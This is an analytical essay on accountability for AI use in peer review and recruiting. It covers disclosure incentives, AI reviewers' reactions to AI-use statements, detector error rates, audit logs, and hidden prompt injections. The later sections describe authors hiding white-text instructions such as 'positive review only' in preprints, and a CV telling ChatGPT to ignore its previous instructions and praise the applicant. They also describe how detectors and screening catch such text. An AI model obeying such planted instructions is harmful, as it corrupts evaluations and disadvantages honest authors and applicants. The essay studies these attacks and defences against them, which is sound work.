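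Trust in people who disclosed AI use fell even when they said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people with favourable views of technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate, or less proper.

Trust fell even further if somebody else exposed the AI use. This gives people a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. Let *d* be the cost of disclosing, *c* the cost of being exposed and *p* the chance of exposure. Silence costs *p* × *c* on average, so a person who considers only their own interests will disclose if

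*p* > *d*/*c*.

If exposure is three times as bad as disclosure for someone who used AI, they are better off disclosing only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. ICML's hidden instructions probably caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke its ban, if the anonymous survey is a fair guide to how many they missed. At that rate, reviewers would be better off disclosing only if exposure were more than five times as bad.

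A ban gives people even less reason to disclose. Admitting to AI use brings the same penalty as being caught, so *d* equals *c*, and silence is the better choice unless exposure is certain. This supports an argument Kim and colleagues cite, that bans on AI in peer review mainly encourage people to conceal their use of it. A ban can still deter some people from using AI at all, as ICML's did.

Some audiences don't penalise disclosure. Leysen and colleagues describe a study in which machine learning experts rated research abstracts that were human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated. Experts who were told how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess. A clear statement of whether AI was used may reassure readers who already suspect it in everything they read.

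### Do AI reviewers penalise disclosure too?

As official AI reviews spread, models will also read papers' AI-use statements. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and made up to nine versions of each, changing only the text of the AI-use section. Six AI systems, including models from Anthropic and Google, wrote 23,652 reviews or ratings of them. Any consistent difference in how the systems judged versions of the same paper must come from the statement.

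| What the statement said AI had done | Change in rating compared with "no AI", on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Helped with writing, code or research | Between −0.07 and +0.13, none of it statistically significant |
| Planned and ran the experiments, with authors reviewing each step | Between −0.48 and +0.03, with a significant fall for three of the six systems |
| Everything | Between −4.12 and −0.22, with a clear fall for all six |

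Small penalties can still change decisions. The researchers simulated a conference in which one AI system rated all the papers and accepted the best 27.4%. They then changed the statement of one accepted paper at a time from "no AI" to the one disclosing AI use in planning and running experiments. The three systems with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than a second review alone would have.

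This preliminary study used one wording for each level of AI use, and its statement about experiments was more explicit than most real ones. Real conferences also combine several reviews. Still, the result is reassuring for authors who used AI as an assistant, though the minority who let it run their research should take it as a warning.

Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers should judge the data, code and analysis, regardless of who or what produced them. This is right when reviewers can check the work, but they rarely rerun experiments, so it is reasonable for them to ask how carefully the authors supervised an AI system that ran them. It is harder to defend lowering a paper's rating because of AI use without checking further.

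### What disclosure makes possible

Disclosing AI use can lower trust for good reason. If a professor skimmed the essays and let a chatbot choose the marks, students should trust the marks less. But people also unfairly penalise a professor who used AI only for proofreading.

The main argument for disclosure is that it lets other people discount, check and contest a judgement. An area chair who knows that two reviewers consulted the same model can avoid counting its objection twice and can check that the references in those reviews exist. An author who knows that a model supplied an objection can ask whether the reviewer verified it. Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-Review*, argue that authors have a right to know whether a model helped review their paper. The argument for telling litigants about a judge's use of AI is similar.

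Disclosure can also protect the person who makes it. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a disclosure made in advance is useful evidence if a detector later leads to a false accusation. A reviewer who has already said that a model polished the English is in a better position than one who says so only once accused.

These benefits depend on who receives the information. ICLR now collects original assessments from reviewers who used a model, but does not show them to authors. Senior area chairs and programme chairs may use them to check the quality of reviewing. Withholding the assessments from authors protects reviewers from embarrassment over rough notes, but it also prevents authors from using those notes to contest an objection.

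### Disclosure without automatic penalty

If people hide AI use because disclosing it puts them at a disadvantage, institutions could try to reduce that disadvantage. One proposal is to ask only about uses that matter. Based on their survey, Mohapatra and Pruthi would make disclosure compulsory for three tasks, recommended for 13 and optional for five. A short list is easier to follow, but the categories need clear boundaries. ICLR, which has a longer list, requires authors to disclose that AI helped to "implement methods" but only recommends disclosure if it helped to "create or edit software code". An author who used AI to write the code for a new method could cite either line.

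Researchers in the same survey also thought disclosure more necessary when AI did most of the work with little supervision than when the author did most of it. A disclosure form could therefore ask what the person checked, which would help readers decide how far to trust the result.

Another proposal is to collect the information but keep it from people or systems likely to misuse it. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider withholding the AI-use statement from AI reviewers. Mohapatra and Pruthi would hide statements about language help during review, because they may reveal that an author is not a native English speaker and expose the author to bias. Withholding works well for authors' statements but less well for reviewers' statements, because an area chair who never sees them cannot account for reviewers having used the same model. A conference could instead show area chairs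 the disclosures after they have assessed each objection but before they weigh how far the reviewers agree.

A third approach is to penalise false statements and bad work rather than AI use. ICLR's policy for reviewers comes close. It permits limited AI use but treats a substantial mismatch between the original assessment and the final review as misrepresentation, for which the conference may reject all the reviewer's papers. However, reviewers who disclose AI use have more to do than those who deny it, because only they must file extra material. ICLR advises them to consider skipping the model and submitting their own text. The extra work may discourage AI use, but it also makes denial the quickest option. Asking every reviewer for a few sentences of initial assessment would remove this advantage, but would create more work for people who never used a model.

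Requiring everyone to say whether they used AI, including people who didn't, would also help. Silence could mean that somebody didn't use a model, forgot to mention it or hid it, whereas a false "no" is a clear lie. A statement of non-use may therefore be one of the most useful parts of a disclosure for accountability, although respondents in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought it the least necessary.

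Institutions can remove penalties only to a limited extent, because they most want to know about the uses they are least willing to permit. A reviewer who let a model find all the faults in a paper will not admit it if the conference would then reject the reviewer's own submission. But if the admission has no consequences, the conference has in effect allowed reviewers to delegate their main task. A reasonable compromise would be not to punish a reviewer who promptly admits it, but to have them redo the assessment or hand it over to someone else.

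A conference could test this by promising a random half of its reviewers that they will not be punished for admitting AI use. It could then compare how much AI use each group discloses by name with how much it reports in an anonymous survey. If the promise works, the gap should be smaller in the group that received it.

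## What evidence can show which AI shaped a decision?

Someone who denies using a model may be telling the truth. An institution that doubts the denial needs other evidence, which can bear on three separate questions:

1. Did the person use a model?
2. What did the model contribute to the judgement?
3. Did that contribution change the outcome?

Evidence that someone used an AI tool doesn't show that they used it for a particular decision, or that it affected the outcome. For example, a company's network records may show that a recruiter opened a chatbot four minutes before rejecting an applicant, but the recruiter may have asked about something unrelated, such as a train timetable. Even if the question was about the applicant, the recruiter may already have decided.

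### What each kind of evidence proves

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how much they can prove across all three questions, assuming that the evidence is genuine.

| Rank | Evidence | Did the person use a model? | What did it contribute? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System log with inputs and outputs | Yes, for that system | Everything the model supplied | Only if the log includes the person's earlier view |
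| 2 | Draft history | Perhaps, if a long passage appears at once | Which points appeared, and when | Sometimes, if a score changes between drafts |
| 3 | Admission | Usually convincing | Whatever the person remembers and will tell | Only the person's own belief |
| 4 | Planted marker | Almost certain if present | Only that a model influenced the text | No |
| 5 | Account and network records | Yes, but perhaps for something else | Nothing, unless they include the conversation | No |
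| 6 | Invented citation | Probably | At least one item that nobody checked | Sometimes, if the decision relied on it |
| 7 | AI-text detector | Possibly | Very little | No |

If only the first question mattered, planted markers, such as the phrases ICML used to catch reviewers, would move up to near the top of the order. However, some reviewers told Kim and colleagues that the method was "already obsolete" because people and newer models can get around it.

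People can also tamper with most of this evidence. A chat history from a personal account may be as detailed as a system log, but its owner can delete it or hand over only the harmless conversations. Someone can fake a draft history by retyping a chatbot's answer a sentence at a time.

An invented citation is good evidence that nobody checked the source. It usually suggests that a model produced it, but a person may have copied it from someone else's paper. Courts have not treated it as automatic proof of misconduct. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations, but not two others accused of fraud. A Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references, according to Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student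 his place in master’s programme*.

The third question is the hardest, because nobody can observe what the decision would have been without the model. The best substitute is a record of what the person thought before seeing the model's output. If a reviewer gave a paper 4 out of 6 beforehand and 2 afterwards, and the only new objection came from the model, the model very probably changed the score. Whether it also changed the decision depends on the other reviews and how the area chair weighed them.

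### How reliable are AI-text detectors?

Detectors rank last, but institutions use them widely because a detector needs only the finished text. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, when no reviewer could have used ChatGPT. They then had models write new reviews of the same papers, expand a human reviewer's key points into a full review, or polish a human review without seeing the paper.

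The table gives the share of reviews that three of the detectors each labelled as AI-written in the part of the test that used more models and more varied instructions. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products, and Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the three free tools.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
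| A model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| A person wrote it without AI | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The commercial detectors are good at recognising text that a model wrote, but they gave nearly the same result whether the model had formed the judgements itself or put a person's judgements into prose. Their results are therefore weak evidence of who judged the paper. Pangram's 21% estimate for ICLR 2026 is open to the same doubt.

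The polished reviews matter most for fairness, because many conferences allow polishing. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a review "mixed", and the 3.1% and 3.4% include only reviews they labelled fully AI. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model, so two reviewers who followed the same rule could face very different risks of a false flag, depending on which model they used.

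Rewriting a review to avoid a false accusation can make one more likely. Saha and colleagues put some polished reviews through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to look human, and the share that GPTZero labelled as AI rose from 3.0% to 65.6%. Corrections from the writing assistant Grammarly were much safer. Of 100 reviews corrected with Grammarly, Pangram labelled none as AI and 11 as mixed.

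Under a complete ban, the main problem is instead missed violations. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so it would miss about three-quarters of these minor violations.

Polishing a review with AI can also change its content. Saha and colleagues found that the model was more likely to add technical points the reviewer had not made when they gave it the paper along with the review, left out the instruction to preserve the content, or set a generous word limit. A reviewer may then honestly say "I only polished it" about a review that contains a model's criticism. Comparing the drafts would reveal the added criticism, but a detector's label would not.

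These results may overstate how well the detectors work, because the detectors could have been trained on the old human reviews. Nihar Shah, a co-author, helped to develop the hidden-instruction method, an alternative to detectors. But *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) also found that detectors often flagged lightly polished text outside peer review. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a newer detector on the same collection of reviews and reports that it still frequently labelled polished human reviews as AI.

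Higher accuracy figures can come from easier tests. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports 99.61% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 0.23%. Its AI reviews included 1,000 that models had written to avoid detection, so it tested demandingly whether the system catches cheats. But the data had no human reviews polished by a model, so the false-positive rate doesn't apply to the honest reviewers most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

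A more promising approach examines the claims in a review instead of its wording. *Sem-Detect* (2026) relies on the finding that different models tend to make similar points about a paper, while AI polishing leaves a person's own points largely intact. It correctly identified 91.18% of AI reviews and 91.61% of polished ones, but it also classified 35.38% of untouched human reviews as polished. That mistake is harmless if polishing is allowed, but under a ban it would put more than a third of compliant reviewers under suspicion.

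### Why a small error rate accuses many people

Suppose that 30,000 honest reviewers submit one review each, and a detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will accuse

30,000 × 0.01 = 300

honest people. The *base rate*, meaning how common rule-breaking is, determines how much an accusation is worth. Let *H* be the number of honest reviews, *D* the number that break the rule, *f* the false-positive rate and *s* the share of rule-breaking reviews that the detector catches. The share of accused reviewers who are innocent is

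*Hf* / (*Hf* + *Ds*).

If another 1,000 reviewers broke the rule and the detector catches 95% of them, it flags 950 of them and 300 innocent reviewers, so 24% of the accused are innocent. If only 200 broke the rule, the detector is just as accurate but flags 190 of them and the same 300 innocent reviewers, so 61% of the accused are innocent.

The error rate also has to be measured on the kind of text that honest people actually submit. Suppose the conference allows polishing, and 10,000 of the 30,000 honest reviewers use it. Pangram reports about one false positive per 10,000 untouched human texts, which would mean about two false accusations among the other 20,000 reviewers. The 3.1% rate that Saha and colleagues found for polished reviews would add another 310. An organiser who applied Pangram's figure to all 30,000 would expect about three false accusations instead of 312.

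Requiring two detectors to agree protects honest reviewers less when both detectors make the same mistakes. If each wrongly flagged 1% of the 30,000 honest reviews and their errors were independent, both would flag only about three of the same reviews. But if the same smooth phrasing triggers both detectors, the second will also flag many of the 300 reviews wrongly flagged by the first. Counting their agreement as extra evidence can then count the same evidence twice, as it can when reviewers who consulted similar models agree.

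Disagreement between AI detectors is a useful warning. The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026) describes a student at Adelphi University in New York whose essay was flagged as "100 per cent" AI-generated by the plagiarism checker Turnitin but classified as entirely human by two other detectors. A New York court annulled the finding in January 2026. Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that some universities are giving up on the technology.

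### What a sanction should require

A detector's result is a reasonable ground for reading a review more closely, but it should not be enough for a penalty. Before punishing anyone, an institution should have:

- evidence about this particular case that does not depend on writing style, such as a planted phrase, a log or an invented source
- evidence that fits the rule, since proof that someone used a model is enough under a ban but not where some uses are allowed
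- a response from the accused, who should see the evidence first and be able to offer drafts or explain the judgement
- a decision by a person who did not bring the accusation, with a right of appeal.

Harsher penalties should also require stronger evidence. Asking a reviewer to explain an objection is a small burden, so a detector's flag may justify it. Rejecting the reviewer's own paper may waste months of work by several people. A reviewer who explains the objection well may still have used a model, but the explanation shows that they own the judgement, which may matter more.

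Conferences have often taken this approach. Like ICLR in 2026, they typically act only on verifiable evidence of misuse, as Saha and colleagues note.

The 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS, for papers that argue for a point of view, went further. It required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) explains that the organisers split each paper into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that Pangram flagged. They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions:

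| Share of passages flagged | Other evidence the organisers required | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one above this level | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors had denied using AI or had made no statement | 22 |

This is stronger evidence than a detector's label on a short review. If Pangram's errors were independent from passage to passage, it would be very unlikely to flag nearly every passage of a paper that a model had only polished. But Saha and colleagues point out that an author's style could cause the same error throughout a paper. The organisers tested each kind of permitted AI use on only ten passages. Pangram flagged none, but zero errors in ten tests is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26% per passage.

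Authors could use a version history to defend another 123 papers, in which 80% to 90% of passages were flagged. They had to identify a draft from before the AI editing, one from just after it and the final paper, and show that the AI had added no new substance. This is a good test because it is based on what the model contributed. It is less fair because the policy NeurIPS quotes contained no instruction to keep such a history, although the organisers said they might accept other evidence, and because authors normally could not appeal the 178 rejections, even if they had kept every draft.

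### An audit trail for a mixed process

Asking for drafts after an accusation favours people who happened to keep them. An audit trail avoids this by creating the record while people are deciding. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that an explanation must record the reasoning as it occurred, because a summary written later may leave out or tidy up what happened.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes what an organisation should record about the models it builds or deploys. Entries should be in time order and easy to search, and should cover technical details as well as human decisions, such as who approved a model and why. In one of the paper's scenarios, a hospital investigates whether an AI note-writing assistant has caused missed follow-ups. The hospital needs to know which version was running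 and how often doctors accepted the assistant's text with few changes.

A mixed process needs the same information about the official AI, plus a record for each person who makes a judgement. In the invented example below, a reviewer has used a conference's approved model to check a proof.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Paper 5120 |
| Person | Reviewer 417 (a separate file links the number to a name) |
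| System and version | The conference's approved assistant, version 3.2 |
| Input | The paper, and the question "Does the proof of Lemma 3 hold?" |
| Output | "The proof fails when *n* is odd," followed by a worked example |
| Time | 9 March, 14:12 |
| Role of the AI | Finding faults |
| Judgement before | Score 4 of 6. Main concern: the experiments are small |
| Judgement after | Score 3. Added an objection to Lemma 3 after working through the example by hand |
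| Later changes | 26 March: the authors replied that the paper assumes *n* is even. The reviewer withdrew the objection and restored the score to 4 |

This record is enough to answer all three questions about the reviewer's score. The reviewer used a model, the model supplied the objection to Lemma 3, and the objection lowered the score by one point until the authors corrected the objection. The record also shows that the reviewer checked the model's example but missed an assumption in the paper, which would be useful to know if the same model misled other reviewers.

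The entries for official AI also need to record when each person first opened the output. AAAI saved logs of how its AI generated reviews, but such logs don't show whether an area chair read a review before or after forming an opinion.

The record must also be *tamper-evident*, meaning that nobody can change it unnoticed. One common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes the reviewer's first score from 4 to 3, the codes no longer match. An outside body should keep a copy of the latest code, because otherwise whoever controls the log could recalculate all the codes. The method cannot stop someone from entering false information in the first place.

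Someone also has to join up records from different systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that when several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them must keep the audit trail coherent. In peer review or hiring, the equivalent is the institution that runs the process, even if a supplier provides the model.

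### What the official log misses

Now suppose the reviewer uses a chatbot on a personal phone instead. The conference's log for the afternoon might read:

| Time | Official log | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Reviewer 417 downloads paper 5120 | Downloads the paper |
| 14:10 | (no entry) | Gives it to a personal chatbot and asks for its weaknesses |
| 14:25 | Reviewer 417 enters an initial score of 3 | Copies the chatbot's score |
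| 14:40 | Reviewer 417 submits the review and reports no AI use | Submits the chatbot's objections in their own words |

Every log entry is accurate except the reviewer's own statement. The "initial judgement" in the log is really the chatbot's. ICLR treats using AI to write the initial assessment as misrepresentation, but it would need evidence that a reviewer had done so.

An empty log shows only that the person didn't use the approved system. Other records may not show whether they used a different AI. An employer can usually see which websites people visit on its own network, but seldom what they type there, and it normally can't see what they do on a phone with a mobile connection. A conference has no network to inspect, because its reviewers work all over the world.

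The log can still help because it preserves the reviewer's false statement, which the organisers can check against a chat history if one turns up. They can also ask the reviewer to explain the initial score. If three reviewers who reported no AI use raise the same unusual and false objection, the organisers know whose records to compare.

### Should everyone get an approved model?

One way to reduce unrecorded AI use is to give people a model good enough that they have little reason to use their own. Several respondents to the ICML survey wanted conferences to provide a vetted model that logs its use. One suggested a "conference-hosted, privacy-preserving LLM restricted to approved tasks".

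The institution would then know the model's version and could choose how the supplier handles confidential papers. Reviewers who can't afford a good subscription would get the same help as everyone else. If the model produced a false objection, the organisers could find every review that might contain it.

If reviewers share a model, they would be more likely to make the same errors. The log would show that they used the same model, but it wouldn't make their judgements independent, so they should enter their own assessments before the model answers any question about the paper's quality.

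Kim and colleagues also warn that people given a tool may still use others. They cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI product to the tools their employer had approved. Restrictions on the approved tools make outside use more likely. A reviewer who wants a list of weaknesses will use another model if the approved one refuses to provide it, so the log would be least complete for people who break the rules.

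The official chatbot experiment at NeurIPS may show how reviewers use such a tool, but it doesn't test accountability. Its logs are anonymous, which is right for research, but an institution that had to answer for a false objection would need a way to find out who made it.

An approved model is worth providing because it is private and convenient and creates better records of honest use, but it is a poor way to catch people who want to hide what they are doing.

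### Objections to logging

Logging every question reviewers ask an AI would put their thinking under surveillance. A reviewer who asks a basic question about statistics might look incompetent, and one who asks many questions might look lazy. Ye warns that detailed records can lead to simplistic judgements about effort. The best response is to record only at decision points, such as when a reviewer enters a score, adds a major objection or changes a recommendation. Ye proposes similar checkpoints, where a person must be able to explain and endorse a judgement, and says they do not require a record of every prompt. The institution should also promise not to use the log to assess people's general performance.

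Under this reply, the invented record must include the question and answer about Lemma 3, because they led to a new objection, but it would leave out twenty earlier questions about background and their answers. If one of those answers had misled the reviewer, the log would not show it. That omission is acceptable in peer review, where recording everything would deter people from asking honest questions. A court or employer might reasonably keep more when a single decision can do serious harm.

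**Confidentiality.** Logs may contain unpublished research, applicants' medical histories or a judge's early doubts. Gathering this material in one place makes it a target for hackers and opposing lawyers. Access should therefore be limited. Staff could see that a record exists but not read it, and a named official could open it only when somebody identifies a specific error. The system should record who opened it and why. Storing names separately, as in the example, gives further protection but does not make the record anonymous.

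A fixed retention period also reduces the risk. A conference could delete the prompts and outputs once the appeal period ends, unless a dispute is still open, and keep only a short record of the decision. The law may require employers and courts to keep some logs longer. The period must at least give the affected person time to discover the problem. Deleting records after 30 days would protect privacy, but an author who receives the decision after two months would be too late to ask for them.

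Storing records costs little, but completing them takes people's time. ICML's main track had 90,822 reviews. If each record took two minutes to complete, reviewers would spend about 3,000 hours in total, or around ten minutes per reviewer. That seems reasonable if software fills in the case, time and model version automatically. It would be much harder to justify if reviewers had to copy out conversations by hand, especially as many already say they use AI because of their workload.

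Logging gives people a reason to use an unlogged model. Ye notes that workers may avoid logged systems if a record of AI help could count against them. Restricting access to the logs and keeping them only briefly makes the approved tool less threatening, but a private chatbot will always be safer for a reviewer who wants to delegate a judgement that the rules reserve for a person.

Institutions can reduce this incentive by making the official record useful to the person who creates it. An early disclosure of AI use, or an initial assessment recorded before the reviewer opened the model, could help clear the reviewer if a detector wrongly flags their work.

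## Who is responsible when someone manipulates an AI judge?

The person being judged may have tampered with the document given to the model, so even a complete record of what the model read and wrote doesn't make its judgement trustworthy. In July 2025, journalists found that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their own papers.

### What the authors hid

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, contained instructions hidden in white text or a tiny font. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Smithsonian magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers* reported that the journal Nature independently found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions.

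Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers by searching for typical phrases and sorted them by the type of instruction they contained.

| What the hidden text told a model to do | Papers |
|---|---|
| Write a positive review | 10 |
| Recommend acceptance | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| Follow a detailed outline that praised four strengths and mentioned only trivial faults | 3 |

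Seven of the papers contained the same text. Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* (2025) quotes Nature as suggesting that a November 2024 social media post inspired some of the authors. In the post, an NVIDIA researcher compared ChatGPT's reviews of a paper with and without a hidden prompt. Many authors therefore probably copied the trick, but they were still asking for a favourable review.

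The 18 papers are a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses other wording and some authors may have removed the text before posting their papers publicly.

### What the authors and institutions said

A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST told Nikkei Asia that adding the text was "inappropriate" and that the authors would withdraw the paper, which was due to appear at ICML 2025. KAIST said it had not known about the text and would set guidelines on AI use. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

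The National University of Singapore announced the withdrawal of one of its researchers' papers from peer review and said it would take responsibility, according to The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025). Some authors may not have known about the hidden prompts. Wu (2025) reports in the Washington Post story *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* that Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University in Canada co-authored two of the papers. Rudzicz told the statistician Andrew Gelman that a co-author had inserted the prompts without his knowledge.

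ICML learned of the problem only after deciding which 2025 papers to accept. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably arranged travel. This was lenient, since travel plans don't affect whether a paper deserved acceptance.

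### An applicant who wrote to ChatGPT

Job applicants use the same trick. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times story, describes a CV for an engineering job that contained an instruction in white text for ChatGPT to ignore its previous instructions and call the applicant "exceptionally well-qualified". The British recruiter Louis Taylor saw it only because he had turned all the text black.

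The applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, got the idea from TikTok. He argued that recruiters were using AI instead of reading applications, and that he only needed a first chance. When Taylor phoned him about it, he responded with "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh". Oliver did not get the job, though it is unclear from the story whether the hidden line was the reason.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector flagged about 1% of 196,682 CVs from the recruiting software company hireEZ. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden keywords, such as skills, but no instructions. Some dated from 2019, before employers commonly screened CVs with language models.

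Hidden text does not prove that an applicant meant to cheat. Manual checks by Zhang and colleagues suggest that about one in seven flagged CVs contained nothing manipulative. Some had decorative text in the background colour or fragments left by a file converter. One recruiter in the New York Times story rejects candidates whenever she finds hidden text. It is fairer to ask them about it first, as Taylor did.

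### Does the text harm only people who break the rules?

The Waseda professor defends the hidden text by arguing that if a conference bans AI, the text can affect only reviewers who break the ban, and those reviewers would be to blame.

But a trap has to expose reviewers who use AI, and the instruction "give a positive review" conceals them. The reviewer submits a favourable review, nobody notices that the reviewer used a model, and the author benefits. Lin points out that a genuine trap would use a neutral or absurd instruction, such as to review a different paper. The phrases that ICML itself planted in 2026 gave the authors no advantage.

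Hidden instructions can also affect people who follow the rules. Lin cites a study of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Under ICML's permissive policy, a reviewer could upload a paper to look for related work, and the model would read any hidden instructions. At AAAI-26, the official AI system read every paper.

Manipulation may hurt honest competitors most. If a conference accepts a limited number of papers, a paper with a manipulated review can take a place from honest authors. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* that a manipulated CV can sometimes outrank one from a better-qualified job applicant.

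Fame Razak, a technology consultant who added instructions for AI screeners to his CV, told the New York Times, "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." Applicants may well have a legitimate complaint if employers screen them with AI without saying so. But an employer's AI can treat all applicants alike, and Razak was trying to make it favour him.

### Three places the text can end up

The same hidden text may reach an official AI system, a private model the reviewer was forbidden to use, or no model at all.

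| | Official system | Banned private model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulator** | Tried to corrupt the decision and may have succeeded | Same | Made the same attempt, without effect |
| **Reviewer** | At fault only for relying on the AI review without reasonable checks | At fault for breaking the ban and submitting a judgement they had not checked | Not at fault |
| **Institution** | Answers for testing the system, screening papers and correcting the result | Answers for failing to screen papers or prepare for predictable breaches of the ban | Should still investigate the attempt |

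The manipulator is almost equally at fault in all three cases, because other people determine where the text ends up. ICML compares hidden instructions to bribery. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe commits misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it.

The bribery analogy works less well for the reviewer. Someone who takes a bribe knows about it, but a reviewer whose chatbot follows a hidden instruction probably does not. That reviewer is responsible for using the chatbot and for passing on its praise, but did not conspire with the author.

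The National University of Singapore said that hidden text in a paper cannot affect the outcome if reviewers do not use AI. This is true, but organisers usually can't tell whether reviewers used AI. ICML's 2025 organisers had banned it, so they had no record that could show whether the handful of accepted papers with hidden text had benefited.

A favourable review doesn't prove that the manipulation worked. Lin cites research in which such manipulation raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Institutions should therefore be able to punish an attempt without proving that it worked. If they keep the paper under consideration, they should have new reviewers assess a clean copy.

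### Why the official route is easier to defend

An institution that runs its own AI system knows which model it uses and what input the model receives. It can test the system on papers with hidden instructions and screen real papers before giving them to the model. If it later finds a manipulated paper, it can remove the hidden instructions, generate several new reviews and compare them with several reviews of the paper as submitted.

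AAAI said its system had safeguards, some based on AI and some on conventional software, to detect and flag adversarial attacks. It had also tested the system against known attacks. These are sensible precautions, but AAAI's overview gives no detection rates, and a system that resists known attacks may still fail against a new one.

A conference can't run the same tests on private models it does not know about. It could try a few popular chatbots, but a reviewer might use another one, or ask a question that makes the chatbot more likely to follow the hidden text.

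A conference can screen every paper before sending it to reviewers, which gives some protection whatever model the reviewers use. ICML told its 2026 reviewers that the organisers would use prompt-injection detectors. Lin recommends comparing the text in the file with the text that software recognises in an image of each page. Anything that appears only in the file is probably invisible to people.

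The choice of detector matters. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on CVs with known hidden text. Two found no more than 7% of the manipulated CVs, and the third labelled most honest CVs as manipulated. The first two searched for explicit commands, but most applicants had hidden only keywords. hireEZ now uses detectors designed for CVs, but these can't protect a recruiter who pastes an unscreened CV into a chatbot.

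Authors who hide text in a paper to manipulate an AI reviewer are responsible for cheating, even if the journal fails to check for it. The blog NeuroDojo (2025) argues that a journal that can't spot such a simple trick deserves the criticism instead. The journal does deserve criticism, because job applicants had used hidden text for years and screening for it is fairly easy. Editors also need to establish who added the text, since the organisers may have planted it themselves, as in the NeurIPS case that The Transmitter reported.

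### Rejecting all of an author's papers

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids prompt injection, including failed attempts. The organisers may reject all submissions by the same author, "regardless whether all authors knew about it". If other conferences or journals ask, the organisers may also tell them who broke the conference's ethics rules.

*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that the penalty can extend to every paper that shares an author with the offending one. Suppose a doctoral student hides an instruction in a paper written with a supervisor, who is also an author of seven other submissions. ICML could reject all eight papers, including some whose other authors have never met the student.

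It is reasonable to hold the supervisor responsible too, because supervisors can check a paper before it is submitted and organisers will often be unable to establish who added the text. If organisers had to prove that each author knew about it, senior researchers would be safer not checking.

The same reasoning does not apply to the other seven papers, whose authors had no chance to check the offending one. Under the rule, ICML "may" reject these papers, so the organisers can be more selective. It would be fairer to reject the manipulated paper and bar those responsible from submitting for a period, because this would affect fewer innocent people.

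### Where does legitimate editing end?

Responsibility is easy to assign when authors hide instructions to an AI reviewer, because they have no honest reason to hide a request for praise. But rewording alone can also raise AI reviewers' ratings, according to an Oxford-led study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (June 2026).

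ICML defines prompt injection as inserting "specially crafted text" with "the intention to manipulate LLMs". Read literally, this could cover a visible sentence that an author rewrote to please an AI reviewer. But ICML also lets authors use AI to help write papers, and in 2026 it offered some of them feedback from a Google model before the deadline. An author who followed that feedback was partly writing for a model, with ICML's encouragement. Intent is also very hard to prove when the same edit could have made the paper clearer.

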